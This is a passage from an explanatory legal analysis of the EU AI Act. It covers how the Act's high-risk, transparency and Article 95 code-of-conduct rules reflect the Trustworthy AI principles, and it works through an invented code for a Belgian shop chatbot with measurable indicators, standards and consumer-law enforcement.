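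Diversity also matters among the people who draft the technical standards, because the standards will give providers a working definition of, for example, representative data. A complainant in a European Ombudsman case had questioned the Commission about the diversity of experts in JTC 21, the committee that drafts the Act's harmonised standards.

### One retailer, two systems

Suppose a retailer buys software that screens CVs. The European Commission's overview of the Act lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, so the full requirements apply from December 2027. Recruiters must be able to override the ranking. The software must withstand tricks such as hidden text that an applicant adds to raise a score. Its training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must check it for bias. The software must keep logs and come with usable instructions, and the retailer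 must tell applicants that it uses the software to help decide about them. The provider must also have systems for managing risk and quality. Of the seven principles, therefore, only societal and environmental well-being has no binding counterpart in the Act.

Even so, the count overstates accountability here. A private retailer does not have to carry out the Article 27 assessment, although a town council using the same software would. The provider can also certify its own software, because biometric systems are the only Annex III use that may need an outside assessor.

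The high-risk rules do not apply to this type of software if the provider put it on the market before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design. The omnibus confirms that this exemption covers new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

The same retailer adds a chatbot to its website to answer questions about orders. Under Article 50, the chatbot's provider must design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, and must mark its text as artificial in a machine-readable form. Of the seven principles, only transparency is reflected in these duties, and only partly, since nobody has to keep logs or explain the answers. These duties fall on the retailer only if it is the provider, for instance because it had the chatbot developed and runs it under its own name.

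This count of one leaves out Articles 4 and 5, which apply to both systems. Article 4 requires support for AI literacy among staff, and Article 5 bans harmful manipulation, among other practices. The manipulation ban protects customers' autonomy but does not require a human to oversee the chatbot. If the chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, the model provider is responsible for the energy record.

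Other laws fill some of the gaps. Existing rights in data protection, consumer and employment law remain "unaffected and fully applicable" under Recital 9 of the Act, reprinted with an introduction in Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (2025). The GDPR covers both the applicant's CV and the customer's order history. It also limits fully automated decisions with serious effects, so a rejected applicant may be able to demand human review well before December 2027.

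Equality law treats the two systems differently. EU directives prohibit discrimination at work based on sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. For access to goods and services, they cover only sex and ethnic origin, although national law often goes further. Consumer law matters more for the chatbot. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she cannot return a faulty toaster, she still has the right to return it, and the shop may be liable for misleading her.

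### Ethics as product safety

Scholars disagree about how much of the Ethics Guidelines became law. Smuha, who teaches law at KU Leuven, calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart" because it treats AI systems like products that common rules can make safe. The objection to this method is that ethical aims become narrower when legislators rewrite them as product requirements.

Ljupcho Grozdanovski's *The ontological congruency in the EU's data protection and data processing legislation* compares the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act with the GDPR. The two laws share many principles, which the GDPR turned into rights that a person can claim. Transparency became a right of access to one's data, and accuracy became a right to have errors corrected. The draft AI Act instead turned the principles into technical requirements for companies, with no comparable rights for people assessed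 by a system. The final Act partly addresses this criticism with a right to complain to an authority and a right to an explanation under Article 86, though both are modest compared with the GDPR's rights.

Grozdanovski cites a related criticism that is harder to answer. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the EU confuses a system's trustworthiness with the acceptability of its risks. Regulators can assess a chemical from data on its hazards, exposure and tonnage. He notes that they seldom have comparable evidence that an AI system has, say, a 40% chance of taking someone's ethnicity into account. Article 9 of the final Act still requires that any risks remaining in a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider, who profits from a favourable judgement, is the first to make it.

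Recital 37 of the omnibus gives the critics some support. It lists the risks that the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks and a lack of transparency. All of these are faults in the system. A recruitment tool could have none of them and still leave applicants with no human to talk to, which someone who takes the Guidelines' concern for dignity seriously would count against it.

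Defenders of the product-safety method reply that only product-safety requirements can be enforced. An inspector can ask for logs, test results or a risk file and penalise a company that has none, but cannot inspect respect for dignity. Grozdanovski partly agrees. He describes technical standards as the means by which human rights protection is "practically achieved", and when asking whether the draft delivered the protection it promised, he answers with a "(relatively thin) 'yes'". He also cites the legal scholar Varju's argument that the legislators had little choice, because they based the Act mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, which favours product rules.

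Requirements can be enforced, as the reply says, but they are not the only rules that can be. Courts also enforce GDPR rights, as the Austrian phone customer's case showed. Product requirements have the advantage of applying before the sale, whereas a rejected applicant can sue only after the harm, and only if she learns what went wrong. Enforceability also does not explain the gaps on energy and participation. An inspector could check an electricity reading or the minutes of a consultation as easily as a risk file, so the legislators must have had other reasons for omitting those duties, most likely the cost to companies.

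## Drafting and judging a code of conduct

Under Recital 27, the seven principles should "in any case" serve as a basis for the codes of conduct governed by Article 95. That article puts duties only on public authorities. Companies do not have to write a code, and those that do can choose most of its content.

### What Article 95 provides

The current text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95*, describes two kinds of code. A code under Article 95(1) applies some or all of the requirements for high-risk AI systems to systems outside that class. For example, a retailer could adopt the logging requirement for a chatbot that answers questions about orders. A code under Article 95(2) can cover any AI system, including a high-risk one. Its commitments need "clear objectives and key performance indicators", figures used to measure whether the company has met those objectives.

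Article 95(2) suggests five subjects for a code: the applicable parts of the Ethics Guidelines, environmental sustainability, AI literacy, inclusive design with diverse teams, and the protection of vulnerable people. The binding rules require little on energy use and participation, so a code can easily go beyond the law on those subjects.

Article 95 is looser than Recital 27, because its open list includes the Guidelines as only one item. A code that dealt only with training staff in AI literacy would fit Article 95(2), although AI literacy is not one of the seven principles. A critic could cite Recital 27 against such a code, but under the case law on recitals, the recital cannot add a condition to the article.

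The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 95 Codes of Conduct for Voluntary Application of Specific Requirements* reproduces Recital 165, which gives the reasoning behind Article 95. The recital recommends objectives and indicators for voluntary codes in general, whereas the article mentions them only in its second paragraph. The recital also advises companies to adapt the high-risk requirements to a system's purpose and lower risk, so a code for a shop chatbot does not have to copy Articles 9 to 15 in full. Recitals 27 and 165 both mention AI models, but Article 95 does not.

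Individual providers or deployers, or organisations that represent them, may draw up a code. They can involve outsiders, and Recital 165 recommends doing so "as appropriate", listing trade unions and consumer organisations among others. The AI Office and the member states must encourage and facilitate codes under Article 95(1) and facilitate those under Article 95(2), but Article 95 gives them no power to approve a code or punish a breach.

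The omnibus changed only paragraph 4 of Article 95. The authorities must now consider the needs of small mid-caps (companies that have just outgrown the definition of small and medium-sized enterprises) as well as smaller firms. Copies of the article from before July 2026, such as Mishcon de Reya's, are therefore still reliable for the first three paragraphs.

The omnibus did not change the Commission's review of the codes either. Under Article 112(7) (European Commission, *Article 112*), the Commission must evaluate the impact and effectiveness of codes for systems that are not high-risk by 2 August 2028 and every three years after that. Article 112 does not require the Commission to publish this evaluation, although it does require it to publish its report on energy-efficiency standards for models.

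The Commission may have little to evaluate, since no code adopted under Article 95 is publicly known as of early December 2026. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a list on the Portuguese government's digital portal, gives publication dates for two codes of practice but describes codes of conduct only in general terms. A company could have adopted a code unnoticed, because Article 95 does not require anyone to register one. The closest thing to a shared code is the Commission's AI Pact, under which more than 100 companies signed voluntary pledges in September 2024. Its core pledges, which are mostly early preparation for the Act, are to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify systems likely to be high-risk and promote AI literacy.

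### Codes of practice and harmonised standards

People easily confuse codes of conduct with two other instruments that have more legal effect.

| Instrument | Who writes it | What it is for | Effect of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct (Article 95) | Companies or their associations | Commitments the Act does not impose | None under the Act |
| Code of practice (Articles 50 and 56) | Experts and companies, in a process the Commission organises | Duties on AI-generated content and on general-purpose AI models | Helps to show compliance, without a presumption of conformity |
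| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | European standardisation organisations, at the Commission's request | Requirements for high-risk systems and duties for models | Presumption of conformity with the rules it covers |

According to recital 41 of the European Union's omnibus regulation, codes of practice do not give a company a presumption of conformity, which would require an authority to treat the company as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary. The legislators used this to justify removing the Commission's power to approve the codes by a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and, for codes on general-purpose models, publishes the result. Providers of those models can still rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance.

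The standards are far behind schedule. The European Parliament's research service reports that the Commission asked the standardisation organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

As of 21 October 2026, the AI Act had one harmonised standard, according to the European Parliament's research service. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard in support of the Act. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has checked it against the Act and cited it in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's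 *General FAQ*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026.

A recruitment software provider that follows EN 18286 can rely on it for the quality management system required by Article 17, but not for the bias checks in Article 10. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as under development.

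The list suggests that the standardisation organisations take up Recital 27's principles mainly where they match a binding article, as human oversight does. Environmental sustainability is covered only by a 2025 technical report, which provides information but no presumption of conformity. Outsiders struggle to follow how the committees make such choices. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to be more open about this work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

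A code of conduct can be based partly on a standard. Once the standard on human oversight is ready, a retailer could commit to following parts of it for its chatbot. That would give the retailer a tested method but no presumption of conformity, because no human oversight requirement applies to the chatbot.

### An invented code for a shop chatbot

Suppose a Belgian online shop wants a code of conduct for its chatbot, which answers questions in Dutch and French about customers' orders. The shop, its code and all its figures are invented. Drafting the code takes seven steps.

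1. Set the scope. The code covers the chatbot in both languages but not the software that sets the shop's prices, and it makes this clear.
2. Choose the principles. The shop picks fairness, human oversight and environmental well-being, because the Act requires little of a chatbot on these points. It lists its legal duties, such as disclosing that the chatbot is a machine, on a separate page.
3. Write an objective for each principle. For fairness, French-speaking customers should get answers as reliable as those Dutch-speaking customers get.
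4. Turn each objective into an indicator with a target. The error rates in the two languages may differ by at most 3 percentage points.
5. Fix the measurement in advance, including what counts as an error, who checks the answers, how many they check and how often.
6. Decide who is responsible and what happens after a missed target. Here the head of customer service has six months to correct the fault. If it persists, staff take over the affected questions.
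7. Publish the code and the results every year, including the bad ones.

For the fourth step, the shop can use the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (ALTAI), which the AI HLEG published in July 2020. It breaks the seven requirements of the Ethics Guidelines into questions for the people who build or use a system. Most of the questions are about whether the organisation has done something, so it can answer "yes" without showing how well the system works. To get an indicator, the drafter has to identify a figure that would prove the "yes".

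| Principle | Question in ALTAI, paraphrased | Indicator and target in the invented code |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Do you have a quantitative test for your definition of fairness? | Error rates in Dutch and French differ by at most 3 percentage points |
| Human oversight | Is there a procedure to stop the system safely when necessary? | 95% of customers who ask for a person reach one within three minutes during opening hours |
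| Environmental well-being | Do you have a way to evaluate the system's environmental impact, such as its energy use? | Electricity per 1,000 answers falls by 10% from the first year's level |

For the fairness target, the shop counts an answer as wrong if it contradicts the order record or the shop's terms of sale. Reviewers check a random sample of 2,000 answers in each language, with the same mix of topics. They find 120 wrong answers in Dutch (6%) and 220 in French (11%). The difference is 5 percentage points, so the shop has missed its target.

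With 2,000 answers in each language, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.7 points at the usual 95% confidence level, so the true gap is probably between 3.3 and 6.7 points. The margin would have been almost 8 points with only 100 answers in each language, too large for the shop to tell whether it had met the target.

If the code said "3%" instead of "3 percentage points", a reader might take it as a relative difference, and the French error rate is about 83% higher than the Dutch one. The shop could also meet the target by letting the Dutch answers get worse until their error rate reached 8%. A second limit, that neither rate may exceed 8%, prevents this.

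The oversight indicator needs a similar precaution. The chatbot's logs record how long customers waited for a person, but only if the software recognised their request. A customer who typed "this is useless, get me someone" and received a link to the returns page might not appear in the figures. The shop therefore needs staff to read a sample of conversations and count the requests that the chatbot missed.

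Energy is the hardest of the three to measure, because the shop buys access to a model that another company runs. The Act gives the shop no right to see that company's energy record. The shop can ask for the figure in its supply contract, or use an estimate and label it as one. If the first year's figure is 500 watt-hours per 1,000 answers, the target is 450. The shop should also publish its total consumption, which can rise even when each answer uses less electricity.

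### How codes fail

Many codes would be impossible to break. If the shop wrote only that it "strives for fair and inclusive service", the 11% error rate in French would not breach its code. Adding an indicator helps little if nobody measures it. A useful test is whether an outsider could tell from the code and the published results alone that the company had failed.

Recent evidence on AI commitments supports this test. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the US government from 2023 onwards. They broke the commitments into detailed criteria and scored each company on its public disclosures. The companies earned just over half of the available points on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. For the commitment to protect model weights (the files that contain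 a trained model), the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The study therefore does not prove that 11 companies left their models unprotected, but it does show that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word. That is a serious weakness in a commitment that depends on public trust. The companies were also mostly large AI developers, so the figures may be a poor guide to how a retailer would behave.

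Older research on industrial pollution suggests that outside checks matter. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared US chemical companies inside and outside the industry's Responsible Care programme, which then had no outside audits or penalties. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. By contrast, in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that US plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires outside audits, cut their emissions faster than other plants. Companies choose whether to join such schemes, so neither comparison fully isolates the effect of audits. Together they are still a good reason to have someone outside the shop check the 2,000 answers.

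The Act sets no penalty for a company that breaks its own code. Article 75b, which the omnibus added, lets the AI Office make a company's commitments binding and fine the company for breaking them, but only if the company offered them during an investigation in order to comply with the Act. The AI Office also supervises only certain systems, such as those whose provider developed the underlying model. The Belgian shop would normally answer to a national authority.

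Some codes also present legal duties as voluntary. One example is the promise "We always tell you when you are talking to AI", when Article 50 already requires the chatbot's design to make this clear. Mixing such promises with real commitments makes the company look better than it is. The invented code avoids this with its separate page.

### When a broken commitment is unlawful

Consumer law can supply the sanction that the AI Act lacks. Directive 2005/29/EC on unfair commercial practices treats a breach of a code of conduct as misleading under Article 6(2)(b) if several conditions are met. The trader must have undertaken to follow the code and must refer to that undertaking in its marketing or other dealings with consumers. The commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. The breach must also be likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they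 would not otherwise have taken.

The last condition will often be the hardest to prove, since few people choose a shop by comparing chatbot error rates. However, the Court of Justice interpreted it broadly in *Trento Sviluppo* (C-281/12), holding in 2013 that even the decision to enter a shop counts. A French-speaking customer who picked the Belgian shop because it advertised equally reliable service in both languages would have a plausible case.

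The condition on firmness makes a vague code legally safer than a precise one, so a company's lawyers may want to delete the indicators that Article 95(2) calls for. It is better to separate targets from promises. The shop can describe the 3-point limit as a target and firmly promise to publish the result every year and act if it misses the target. Missing the target would then probably not breach the code, but failing to publish the 11% would.

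If a company writes its code alone, a court might doubt whether the directive's rule on codes applies, since the definition refers to "traders", in the plural, who agree to follow a set of rules. This may matter little in practice, because Article 6(1) separately prohibits misleading consumers about the extent of a trader's commitments, though only where this is likely to affect their decisions.

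Some claims are unlawful whatever their effect on consumers. The directive's blacklist includes false claims that a trader has signed a code or that a public body has endorsed one. A shop that advertised its code as "approved under Article 95" would break the second ban, because Article 95 does not provide for approval. The list also bans presenting consumers' legal rights as a special feature of the trader's offer. A 2024 amendment, Directive (EU) 2024/825, extends this ban to legal requirements that apply to all products in a category, so it could cover the boast about disclosing AI.

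The same amendment, due to apply from 27 September 2026, affects the energy target. A trader that advertises future environmental performance needs a detailed public plan with measurable targets and deadlines, and an independent expert must check progress regularly. The Belgian shop will therefore need more than a line in its code of conduct if it wants to tell customers that its chatbot will use 10% less electricity per answer.

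All these rules protect consumers, so an employer that buys recruitment software because of the provider's code cannot rely on them. It would have to use its contract or the separate rules on misleading advertising between businesses. Its surest protection is to write the code's indicators into the contract.
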